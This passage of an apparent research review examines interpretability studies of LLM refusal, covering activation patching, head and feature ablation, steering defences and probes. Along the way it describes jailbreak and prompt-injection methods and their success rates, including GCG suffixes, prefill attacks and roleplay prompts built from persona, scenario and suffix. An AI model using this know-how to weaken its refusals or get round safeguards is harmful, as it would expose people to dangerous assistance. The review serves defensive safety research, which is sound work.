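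Copying activations at the harmful word produced refusals even from early layers, as expected, since this changes the subject of the request. The effect was strongest just after that word, in the intermediate layers. It weakened at later tokens but partly recovered at the last one. The best layer for copying became deeper with distance from the harmful word. Hu and colleagues call the position just after the word the refusal onset and argue that the model constructs its refusal there.

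A simpler explanation is that attention may have carried the meaning of "bomb" to the next token by the intermediate layers, so copying that token's activation also makes the request partly about a bomb. The model might then refuse as it usually does, and the decision could be made anywhere later in the computation. As a control, Hu and colleagues copy activations at the positions before the differing word, which has no effect because the activations there are identical in both prompts. This is a good check on the procedure, but it can't separate harmful content from a decision to refuse. A better test would be to copy activations from a run in which the model answers a harmful request, because that run has the harmful content without the refusal.

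Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment provides evidence of sufficiency only. It also doesn't involve jailbreaks. They study those with a detector that reads activations across the whole prompt, which they trained on about 5,500 prompts after filtering out jailbreaks. With a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, the detector caught 85.4% to 96.5% of GCG attacks on three models. This makes sense because GCG adds a suffix to the request, and a suffix cannot alter the activations of the text before it. Hu and colleagues also take the result as evidence that jailbreaks suppress the expression of refusal without removing the intention to refuse. But a detector that recognised only harmful content, and not an intention to refuse, would do equally well, and Luo and colleagues found that recognising a harmful request is a poor guide to whether the model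 will refuse it.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, studied prompt injection, in which text in the prompt gets a model to abandon its developer's instructions. Unlike in jailbreaking, the forbidden request may be harmless. In the main experiment, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters acted as a customer service agent that should discuss only its company's products. The researchers averaged the model's last-token activations over the runs where it resisted an attack, and copied this average into the runs where it complied.

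Copying activations had little effect in the first 18 of 36 layers, but at layer 24 it made the model resist the attack in about 90% of cases. The effect also peaked in late layers in the other four models. Wen and colleagues conclude that late layers mostly control whether the model complies, even though probes can detect the attack from the first layer.

The method is biased towards late layers. In the final layer, the activation at the last token fully determines the first token of the reply, so if that activation is overwritten with the average, the average determines the token instead. In an early layer, the other positions still contain the attack, and later attention can carry information about it back to the last token. The weak effect in early layers therefore doesn't show that those layers are unimportant. Wen and colleagues take part of this into account. Copying only the attention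 output or only the feed-forward output at layer 24 had an effect of about 21% each, so they call the layer a "leverage point" and do not claim that the model makes its decision there.

Their controls are unusually informative. They copied averages from harmless prompts and from other compliant runs, much as Kwon's prefill study used a patch from benign prompts. They also used a random vector as a matched-norm control. In some of these tests, they started from the average compliant activation and moved it in a random direction, by the same distance as the move to the resistant average. These are some results for the same Qwen model, as the percentage of compliant replies that became resistant:

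| Attacks | Layer | Resistant average | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA collection | 24 | 69.6 | 13.0 |
| BIPIA collection | 36 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Gandalf collection | 24 | 65.9 | 31.8 |
| Two more varied public collections | 24 | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| Instructions hidden in retrieved text | 36 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

The BIPIA results at layers 24 and 36 look similar except in the last column, which shows that a random change works just as well at layer 36. The effect at layer 24 is specific to resistance, but it is small for the more varied attacks. The samples are also small, with 23 compliant replies for BIPIA and 44 for Gandalf.

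Another test used only prompts that the model resisted in some sampled runs and complied with in others, so differences between prompts could not explain why the outcomes differed. On these prompts, copying in the average layer 24 activations from resistant runs raised the probability of resisting from 0.57 to 0.93. Copying from a resistant run with matching content raised it to 0.87, while copying the average from compliant runs left it almost unchanged at 0.54. This is good evidence that the copied activations carry more information than the prompt's subject.

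The effect of copying activations depends heavily on the source run. For instructions hidden in retrieved text, Wen and colleagues suggest that averaging activations over 300 different topics blurred the contrast between resisting and complying. In a smaller pilot with other prompts, an average from direct attacks made the model resist in 95.5% of 44 cases at layer 24, compared with 15.9% for an average from the pilot's own resistant runs. The effect was much weaker when the model reasoned before replying, peaking at 21%. In agent tasks, where the model uses tools over several steps, copying at a single token did no better than a random vector. Copying at one token may not be able to change a decision that is spread over many generated tokens.

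### The best place to patch and the best place to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to repair a model's factual knowledge is where patching has the largest effect. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it knew. They first located each fact by causal tracing, which adds random noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer completes the sentence correctly, and then restores activations from the clean run. The tracing effect is a recovery score like the one used in other patching studies, but it uses the probability of the right answer instead of the logit difference. They then edited the model's weights at various layers to replace the fact with a false one, and compared the success of the edit with the tracing effect at the same layer.

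At layer 6, the standard place for this edit, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers, it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. This may be because the edit's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for the tracing effect to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the task that were closer to causal tracing, and even in those the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

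Causal tracing restores a fact that noise has hidden, while editing installs a new one, and a change in one layer can override information stored in another. Similarly, copying activations at a certain layer may restore a refusal even if a lasting defence would work better elsewhere in the model.

Later work mostly supports this separation, although none of these studies examined jailbreaks. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested whether a successful edit shows that the experimenter has found the right place. It optimised edits at attention heads previously linked to truthfulness and at 16 random heads. Edits at the random heads often worked just as well. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for a location unless the experimenter has tried the same edit in other places.

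*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) made the comparison using facts that the experimenters had put in known locations, either the model's original weights or LoRA, a small set of extra trainable weights. A locating method found the right place in 17 of 18 pairs, but the place where a fact was stored matched the better place to remove it in only 17 of 36 cases. Intervening on the extra weights worked better in 35 of the 36 cases, so knowing where a fact was stored could hardly have helped in choosing where to intervene.

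Sometimes another part of the model counteracts the change. In a study of sign errors in mathematics, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) found that later "rescue layers" in a Qwen model counteracted the computation behind the errors, and that steering did not affect those layers. The paper concludes that precisely locating a computation does not necessarily provide a way to control it. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) suggests making a small intervention first and measuring the response, which predicted the effects of stronger interventions better than the location of a representation did.

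*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) is the one partial exception. It trained a Qwen agent to avoid mistakes by adjusting either the whole model or only the layers that causal experiments had identified. Adjusting only those layers took 3.3 million trainable parameters instead of 15 million and worked almost as well, with the remaining need for correction scored at 0.225 compared with 0.205. But two rules written in advance to predict when this would work failed on other model families.

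Ben-Tov and colleagues turned their findings into a defence against jailbreaks. They took the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's tokens to the template tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their size. In three models, this cut the success rate of a collection of GCG attacks from 60% to between 9% and 24%, while scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by at most 2.2 points. So this is a good place to intervene. Showing that it is better than other places would require suppressing a similar share of contributions elsewhere and comparing the results.

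### Damage to nearby behaviour

A repair may stop a jailbreak but also make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble it. Canesse and colleagues built PatchBench to measure this. They ran 15,314 harmful prompts on eight open models, used a classifier and a judge model to find the most harmful answers, and checked the final selection by hand, which left 400 confirmed failures, 50 for each model.

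For each failure, a language model wrote 19 variants that keep the harmful intent, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote 10 harmless prompts, five that keep the original prompt's structure but change its purpose and five that reuse its harmful words in a harmless context. One score is the percentage of the 20 harmful prompts (the original and its variants) that the repaired model refuses, and the other is the percentage of the harmless prompts that it doesn't refuse.

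Although the title of the paper refers to activation patching, the four repairs it tests are forms of steering, and none copies activations between matched runs. AST adds a refusal direction to every prompt. CAST adds one only when the activations match a certain pattern, AdaSteer varies the strength according to how harmful the prompt appears, and AlphaSteer learns a steering rule meant to leave harmless prompts alone. The table also includes MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with all figures in per cent:

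| Method | Llama 8B: harmful refused | Llama 8B: harmless not refused | Llama 8B: MMLU | Gemma 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 4B: harmless not refused | Gemma 4B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 | 18.2 | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 48.2 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 87.6 | 86.7 | 54.4 |
| AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 | 87.1 | 28.4 | 41.2 |
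| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 58.5 | 76.8 | 57.9 |

All four methods made the models refuse many more harmful prompts, but their side effects varied widely. Gemma refused almost the same share of harmful prompts with AST as with AdaSteer, but it also refused about 72% of harmless prompts with AST, compared with about 13% with AdaSteer. CAST lowered Llama's MMLU score by less than 0.1 points but made it refuse 26 more of every 100 harmless prompts.

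The second score can also miss damage, because it counts any reply to a harmless prompt as preserved unless the model refuses. On Gemma, AlphaSteer scored 94.8%, but the MMLU score fell by 10 points, so some of the preserved replies may have become worse. Canesse and colleagues also found that methods differ in which harmless prompts they make a model refuse. Llama with AlphaSteer rarely refused harmless prompts that reused harmful words but often refused those with the same structure as the original request, which suggests that AlphaSteer had partly learned to block a format.

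## Experiments that switch off heads and features

To find out which parts of a model affect refusal, experimenters switch off single attention heads or sparse autoencoder features and check whether refusals appear or disappear. This is more targeted than copying an activation from another run, which usually replaces everything the model has computed at that token and layer. The result of switching off a component can depend on what replaces it. If nothing changes, the component may be irrelevant, or another component may serve the same function.

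### Zeros, averages and values from other runs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses whenever the logit of a refusal word is higher than that of an agreeing word. On one harmful request, an attention head adds 5 to this difference and the rest of the model adds −3, so the total is 2 and the model refuses. The same head adds 4 on the average harmful request and 1 on a harmless one. Three ways of switching it off give different results:

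| Replacement for the head's output | Head adds | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | Refusal |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | Answer |
| Average over harmful requests | 4 | 1 | Refusal |
| Value from a harmless request | 1 | −2 | Answer |

Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head contributes, including any fixed amount it adds to every prompt. Replacing its output on a harmful request with its average over harmful requests removes only what is unusual about that request, which is very little. An experimenter would call the head necessary for the refusal after zeroing it, but not after using the average. Replacing the output with the one from a run on another prompt, called resampling when that run is chosen at random, tests the difference between those two prompts.

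Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally consider it unprincipled to zero a component unless its normal value is 0. Sparse autoencoder features meet this condition, since most are inactive on any given token, but attention heads usually don't. Replacing a component's value with its average can also produce a value that never occurs in the model. For example, if a pair of neurons only takes the values (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), each equally often, its average is (0, 0).

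Papers also use the same name for different edits. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), "mean ablation" makes a head attend equally to every token up to the current one. The head then averages over positions in one prompt, whereas the mean ablation in the table uses an average over many prompts.

### Safety heads and continuation heads

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* uses zeroing to study a form of prefilling in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The attack moves an agreeable opening from inside the user's turn to just after that turn, where the model treats it as the start of its own reply. In the Llama model, this raised the ASR from 0% to 16% on AdvBench, about 25% on JailbreakBench and 58% on MaliciousInstruct.

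The experimenters picked out ten influential heads in this model and zeroed them one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the ASR rose and a continuation head if it fell. They then zeroed up to three heads of each kind together, with these results in per cent:

| Heads zeroed | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 24 | 58 |
| 1 safety head | 20.8 | 28 | 66 |
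| 3 safety heads | 34.0 | 38 | 75 |
| 1 continuation head | 14.8 | 22 | 46 |
| 3 continuation heads | 11.2 | 20 | 44 |
| 3 random heads | 15.6 | 23 | 58 |

The paper had sorted the heads by the same test on the same three collections, so the direction of these effects is expected, although the paper presents the results as confirming the two roles. The size of the effects is more informative. Zeroing three safety heads roughly doubled the ASR on AdvBench, but about two thirds of the attacks still failed, so much of the model's resistance must come from elsewhere. Zeroing three continuation heads stopped only 4 attacks per 100 requests on JailbreakBench.

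The random heads are a useful but not very demanding control. Most heads have little effect on the output, so zeroing three at random probably disturbs the model less than zeroing three influential ones. The ASR is also based on rules that check only the first 32 tokens of each reply and may count broken text as a success.

Amplifying the continuation heads had much larger effects than zeroing them. Multiplying the output of one continuation head by five raised the ASR on AdvBench from 16.0% to 53.9%, whereas zeroing one lowered it by only 1.2 points. The paper concludes that the jailbreak arises from a conflict between the two kinds of head. The amplification results show that such a conflict is possible, but the small effects of zeroing suggest that these particular continuation heads play a minor part in it at their normal strength.

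The paper also tested whether the models could identify harmful requests. Zeroing the safety heads lowered the share that Llama identified from 89.0% to 51.5%, but made no difference in Qwen, which still identified 97.1%. The paper infers that Llama's safety heads recognise harm and Qwen's carry out the refusal. The Llama result is fairly good evidence that its safety heads recognise harm. The Qwen result is harder to interpret, because Qwen's safety heads might also help to recognise harm, with other heads able to do so when the safety heads are zeroed.

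### Measuring heads without removing them

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) looked for similar heads without switching any off. It tested seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded on 22% to 68% of AdvBench requests, compared with at most 3% for the same requests without an attack.

For each head, they calculated how much its output directly favours a refusal word over an agreeing word:

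refusal score = F · u(refusal word) − F · u(agreeing word)

Here F is the head's output, and u(word) is the vector that the model uses to compute that word's logit. In each model, one head stood out for favouring refusal on harmful prompts and another for favouring agreement on harmless ones. He and colleagues then measured both heads during attacks, scaling each so that 1 is the refusal head's normal activity on harmful prompts or the affirmation head's on harmless ones. The results for Llama 2 7B were:

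| Prompt | ASR | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | – | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful | 0% | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 24% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 30% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | 23% | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| GPTFuzz (evolved templates) | 26% | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 36% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting and nesting) | 41% | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon (encryption and code) | 37% | 1.00 | 0.48 |

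GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at full strength, and AutoDAN barely changed the affirmation head, so the table doesn't support the conclusion by He et al. that every attack suppresses the refusal components and strengthens the affirmation components. The GCG and PAIR results suggest that a jailbreak can succeed without suppressing the head that normally contributes most to refusal.

He and colleagues also compared the heads with a probe that uses the model's activations to estimate how safe a prompt looks. Attacks with higher safety estimates tended to have a larger gap between the affirmation and refusal heads, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. The researchers present this as a link between two levels of explanation, but their method makes some correlation likely. They used the probe's direction to choose the refusal and agreeing words, then used those words to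 choose the heads, and the heads write into the same residual stream that the probe reads.

For some attacks, the model refused at first and then answered. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active over the opening words and became less active as the harmful answer began. This is a good reason to follow heads through the whole reply, but the experiment can't show that the change in this head caused the change in the reply. Testing that would require keeping the head active and checking whether the refusal continued.

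The refusal score also misses backup heads and heads that act through later heads.

### When either of two components is enough

Suppose two heads, A and B, can each add 4 to the refusal logit difference, while the rest of the model adds −3. The model refuses if the total is above 0, so either head is enough. What an experimenter finds by removing them depends on how they combine. The table gives the total in three cases:

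| How the heads combine | Neither removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their contributions add up | 5 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| A later layer limits their joint effect to 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| B is active only when A is missing | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

In every case, the model stops refusing only when both heads are removed, so counting refusals after removing one head at a time would miss both. If the heads' contributions add up, measuring the logit difference would still detect both, since removing either one lowers it from 5 to 1. In the other two cases, removing one head doesn't change the logit difference either.

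Mueller calls the case with the limit "overdetermination" and the case with the backup "preemption". He illustrates both with two people throwing rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit together, each would have broken the bottle by itself, so the break doesn't depend on either rock alone. If one rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle, but the other would have broken it had the first one missed.

He argues that redundancy is common in neural networks, so experiments on single components will systematically miss some causes. He thinks missing even a few matters, because models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, and the missed causes would then not be a random sample.

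How often this happens is less certain. Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in language models but had not yet found simultaneous overdetermination. He expects that when components have the same effect, their contributions will usually add up, so each contribution will be measurable. If he is right, experimenters looking for redundant components should measure logits as well as attack success.

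Removing both components together gives a simple test. Let E be the fall in the logit difference after a removal. Then

interaction = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

When the heads' contributions simply add, the interaction is 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. In the other two cases it is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4, because the heads are redundant. The interaction is negative if the heads work in a chain, where removing either one has most of the effect of removing both.

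There is only weak evidence that the safety heads in Llama 2 are partly redundant. On AdvBench, zeroing one head raised the ASR by 4.8 points, and zeroing a second and third added 6.3 and 6.9 points. The increases may have grown because the remaining heads partly compensate for the zeroed ones, or because the later heads have stronger effects on their own. On MaliciousInstruct, the increases shrank from 8 points to 5 and then 4.

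### Self-repair

Researchers have measured this kind of compensation most carefully outside safety research. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to work without them.

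*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect for individual heads in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, using a million tokens of text. It replaces a head's output with one from another run and compares the change in the head's direct contribution with the change in the final logit:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct contribution

If the direct contribution falls by 3 but the logit falls by only 1, the self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2. Self-repair was substantial for many heads in the later layers, but it was incomplete, so removing a head still caused a small, noticeable change. This suggests that experiments on single heads can still detect an effect if their measure is sensitive enough.

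Compensation doesn't require a spare copy of the missing part. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name into the answer. After removing them, it attributes the compensation to later heads by

share of repair = (y − x) / total of (y − x) over all later heads

where x and y are a head's contribution before and after the removal. Two heads that normally push against the right answer accounted for 39% of the repair. A head whose contribution goes from −3 to −1 counts as 2 units of repair, even though it still pushes the wrong way. In a safety experiment, removing a head that promotes refusal might similarly weaken the heads that oppose refusal, and the total would change less than expected.

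### Features that become active when others are removed

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found evidence of similar compensation in refusal. They zeroed sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B while the models responded to 861 harmful prompts, and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the responses. Zeroing the features they had identified led to harmful answers on about 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Zeroing the same number of random active features did so on only 5 prompts in Gemma and none in Llama, so general disruption to the models is unlikely to explain the result.

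In Llama, 77 of the 110 features were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter, as were 1,656 of the 2,538 features in Gemma. Setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing by itself. But when Prakash and colleagues left these features out of the edit, the number of harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma.

They conclude that when the active features are removed, the inactive ones switch on and compensate. It is hard to dispute that the inactive features switch on, because zeroing a feature only has an effect if it would otherwise have become active. Anyone who looked only at features active in the normal run would have missed them.

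It is less clear that the newly active features are a backup for refusal, especially in Llama, where 74% of them became active on system tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that begins the text. The request comes after that marker and can't affect the activations there, so the edit itself must have switched those features on. They could still promote refusal at later tokens, but they could also just disrupt the reply. The HarmBench classifier counts harmful answers, so a fall in its count doesn't show whether the other replies were refusals or nonsense.

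In Gemma, the newly active features were spread over more tokens, and another test supports the idea that they are a backup for refusal. Prakash and colleagues raised the features' activity at the first token while the model answered harmless requests. At lower strengths, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher ones it refused to discuss it. The same test made Llama produce garbled text containing the word "no", which is weak evidence of a backup, so the case for one is stronger in Gemma.

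The two models also differed in how their features depend on each other. Prakash and colleagues identified a second group of features related to the first. Zeroing only the second group produced harmful answers in 330 of 372 cases in Llama but only 8 cases in Gemma. In Llama, it also turned off 12% of the active features in the first group and reduced the activity of the rest by 81%, so the first group seems to depend on the second rather than serve as a backup for it.

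These details may depend on which autoencoders are used. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30% of their features, and they recommend repeating the experiment with several autoencoders.

### Three features and four attacks

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* also cites redundancy to explain why zeroing three features restored refusal in none of four successful attacks on Llama 2 7B. The three features made up only about 15% of the activity that newly appeared under attack. The paper mentions a preliminary analysis in which related features became more active after the three were zeroed, but doesn't show the results.

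Compensation may not be needed to explain the failure, since the edit removed only 15%. But one of the four attacks had only three newly active features, so the edit should have removed them all. The refusal still didn't return in that case, which redundancy among the newly active features can't explain.

The experimenters may also have chosen the wrong features, since the paper concedes that a very active feature may have little influence on the output. A bigger problem is that the comparison prompt was a harmless request, often on the topic from which the attack started, instead of the same harmful request asked plainly. Features that became more active under attack could therefore represent the harmful content, and some might promote refusal, in which case removing them would make a refusal less likely.

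The relevant computation may also lie outside the examined features. The main analysis covered only the outputs of feed-forward modules in the first 6 of the model's 32 layers. In two of those layers, the features explained 21% and 44% of the variation in these outputs. A correction term supplied the rest, and zeroing a feature leaves that term in place.

Zeroing is also a limited way to repair a jailbreak. If an attack works by weakening a feature that promotes refusal, zeroing other features may not restore that feature. Kumar and Ahuja restored refusals in a newer Llama model with patches that could strengthen or weaken features, and they chose the features by estimated effect instead of activity. The same method might not work here, but their result makes a poor choice of features at least as plausible an explanation as redundancy.

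Finally, four attacks are too few to rule out a useful effect. An edit that restored refusal in half of all successful attacks would still fail on all four about 6% of the time. The replies were also only ten tokens long, and at least one "success" opened much like a refusal before giving technical content. Longer replies would make successes and failures easier to judge.

### Testing components together

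The best joint test depends on how the components combine. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes OR gates, where any one input is enough; AND gates, which need every input; and ADDER gates, where inputs add up. It proves that corrupting components one at a time cannot recover a complete OR gate and that restoring them one at a time cannot recover a complete AND gate, though both methods recover ADDER gates. To find everything that supports a behaviour, an experimenter has to include every input to the OR and ADDER gates, but only one input to each AND gate.

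A natural way to find a backup component is to remove the component already known to matter and test the others again. If A is the known component and B is its backup, removing A makes B active, and removing B as well ends the refusal. This takes only one extra round of tests for each known component.

Simultaneous overdetermination is harder to find because switching off either component alone has no effect, so the experimenter has to test combinations. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, which make 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, in which the experimenter builds up a set one component at a time. But the individual effects give the experimenter no basis for picking either component first.

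He also recommends activating components where they are normally inactive, which avoids this problem. If A and B are both inactive in a jailbroken run, activating either one will restore the refusal, so experimenters can find both without testing pairs. They still need to use realistic values, because amplifying a component to five times its normal strength can have a large effect, as it did with the continuation heads.

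Removing many heads or features at once may change jailbreak success only because it damages the model, so the experiment needs a control that removes an equally influential set of other components. The removed set may also include components that contribute nothing. Restoring components one at a time identifies some of these. But if two components are redundant, each will look unnecessary while the other is removed or while it is present, depending on how they combine, so the experimenter should also restore components in pairs.

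For the four attacks on Llama 2, a better experiment would start by zeroing all the newly active features together. If the model still didn't refuse, redundancy among those features could not be the reason. A second run could take the features that the attack had weakened and reset them to their values from a run where the model refused the same request. If this restored the refusal and zeroing did not, the attack probably succeeds by suppressing something the model needs in order to refuse.

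## Whether results carry over to another prompt style

Experiments on refusal usually cover a few kinds of prompt, but users can make a harmful request in many other ways. Whether a finding holds for another prompt style depends partly on the kind of finding. A probe trained on one kind of jailbreak may not predict which attacks of another kind succeed, a vector computed from one kind may not restore refusals in another, and an attention head may not play the same role in both. Even if the head does play the same role, an edit that stops 60% of attacks in one style may stop only 10% in another.

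Two studies give different but compatible evidence about how much jailbreaks have in common, because they measured different things. In one, a vector from a single class of jailbreak stopped most attacks from other classes. In the other, probes trained on some attacks often failed on new ones.

### One vector against many kinds of jailbreak

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, used 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. The types included assumed personas, requests for a poem or an encyclopedia article, and optimised suffixes. For each type that worked well on a model, they compared the jailbreak and plain versions of the same requests at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer:

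v = average of (h jailbreak − h plain)

They scaled these vectors to the same length and subtracted each one separately at every token of runs in which a jailbreak had succeeded. The test set contained 20 successful jailbreaks of each type, so the attack success rate before steering was 100%.

In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the success rate after steering averaged between 0% and 13.9%, depending on the model and the vector. These averages include the jailbreak type that the vector came from, but excluding it would raise the highest average to at most 15.0%. Even the vectors from GCG's gibberish suffixes stopped every attack in the three models where Ball and colleagues tried them. A random vector of equal length left 57% to 71% of the attacks working, so disturbing the activations alone explains a substantial part of the effect, but far from all. Results were similar in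 three Llama models that are harder to jailbreak, although those tests used only two or three types of attack and at most 50 examples.

The edit also lowered scores on the MMLU knowledge test, by up to 2.8 points in the Vicuna and MPT models and by 16 points in Qwen, where the vectors stopped almost every attack. The Vicuna results are therefore better evidence than the slightly more impressive Qwen results.

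Ball and colleagues suggest that different jailbreaks may exploit a common internal mechanism, but the result can be explained without one. The models refused the plain requests and usually answered the jailbroken ones, so every vector includes the difference between refusing and answering. Subtracting any of these vectors pushes the model towards refusal. Two attacks could therefore work in quite different ways and still produce vectors that are interchangeable for this purpose.

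To look for the common part, they computed a harmfulness direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them, removed it from each jailbreak vector, and repeated the steering. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still worked:

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Vector without harmfulness direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
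| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |

Removing the harmfulness direction eliminated about 70% of the vectors' advantage over a random vector in the Vicuna models, half of it in Qwen, and almost none in MPT. So the shared part of the vectors that stops attacks is mostly along this direction in the Vicuna models, but not in Qwen or MPT. The direction may not represent harmfulness alone, since adding it made models refuse harmless questions.

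How much a jailbreak lowered the harmfulness reading was also a poor guide to how often it succeeded. Requests for poems lowered the reading more than most types did, yet they were among the less successful attacks. One persona attack lowered it relatively little in Qwen but succeeded 96% of the time.

### Probes that fail on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, built a collection of 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They ran these attempts on five open models and trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the activation at the last prompt token, averaged over all layers. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that can detect more complicated patterns.

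When the test prompts came from the same attack methods as the training prompts, the probes were right at least 70% of the time in every model, and more than 80% in three. Kirch and colleagues then left out one of the ten most successful attacks during training and tested the probe on it. Average accuracy on the omitted attacks ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and type of probe, and was under 70% in every model except Ministral. The more complicated probes did no better overall than the linear ones.

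They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of the prompt, but acknowledge that universal features may exist and that their probes may have missed them. Low accuracy is weak evidence for distinct features, because a probe can find the right direction and still fail by putting its cut-off in the wrong place.

The results for one Llama model suggest that this happened. Its strongest attack succeeded on only 14% of requests, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right at least 86% of the time on any attack. The trained probes averaged only 55% to 64% accuracy on new attacks, so they must have predicted success far too often. This is probably in part because half of their training examples were successes, while the tests seem to have used all 300 requests for the left-out attack, most of which failed.

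### Why steering can carry over when a probe does not

A probe has to separate successes from failures within an attack, while steering only has to push the successes far enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a projection measures how strongly an activation points towards refusal:

| Attack | Successes | Failures | Successes after adding 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 3 |

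A probe trained on attack A would learn to predict success for values below 2. On attack B it would predict success every time, so if 14% of those prompts worked, its accuracy would be 14%. The direction still ranks the prompts perfectly within each attack, with an AUROC of 1. Adding 4 along the direction moves the successful prompts from both attacks past the level at which the model refuses. The attacks may have different cut-offs because other parts of the activation also affect the reply.

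The studies also used different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared jailbreaks with plain requests, so their vectors contain whatever separates an answered prompt from a refused one. Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones, a smaller difference that is easier to confuse with the style of a particular attack. Luo and colleagues had already found that a probe trained on harmfulness and one trained on attack outcomes can rank the same prompts very differently.

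Differences between the models are probably not the whole explanation, because both studies included the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. On that model, jailbreak vectors left 9% to 18% of successful attacks working, compared with 57% for a random vector. The strongest attack on it succeeded only 14% of the time.

Kirch and colleagues provide further evidence that a probe can often misjudge new attacks and still guide an edit that works on another prompt style. They used their probes to guide edits in a middle layer, with strengths chosen to keep MMLU scores roughly unchanged, and tested the edits on 100 plain harmful requests. Average harmful compliance across the five models fell from 21.0% to 15.2% with the linear probe and to 4.8% with a small neural network.

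But these were plain requests, not the left-out attacks, so the experiment doesn't compare reading and steering on the same prompts. A better test would train a probe without one attack, then measure its AUROC on that attack and how many of the attack's successes can be stopped by steering along the probe's direction. If the AUROC were high, the earlier failures would have come from the cut-off. If it were close to 0.5 and steering still worked, the direction would control refusal without explaining why some of these attacks succeed and others fail.

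### Eight versions of a roleplay prompt

In the studies above, one style differs from another in many ways at once. Chowdhury and colleagues changed the prompt in smaller steps. They divided each of their four roleplays into three parts:

- a persona, which tells the model who it is and what its assignment is
- a scenario, which presents the request as part of a situation
- a suffix, which gives the task, the rules and the form of the answer

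The suffix here is ordinary text, unlike the optimised suffixes of GCG. Including or leaving out each part gives eight versions of the prompt, one of which is the plain request. They ran all eight on 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. These are the results for three models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5), in per cent, averaged over the two collections and four roleplays:

| Parts included | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
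|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 | 8.1 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 | 9.0 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 | 16.7 |
| Suffix | 26.4 | 64.6 | 9.0 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9 | 40.3 | 8.8 |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 | 15.4 |

No single part had much effect on its own, but any two together got harmful help on at least half of the requests. The persona-scenario and scenario-suffix pairs had almost the same refusal rate, but their rates of harmful compliance differed by 15 percentage points.

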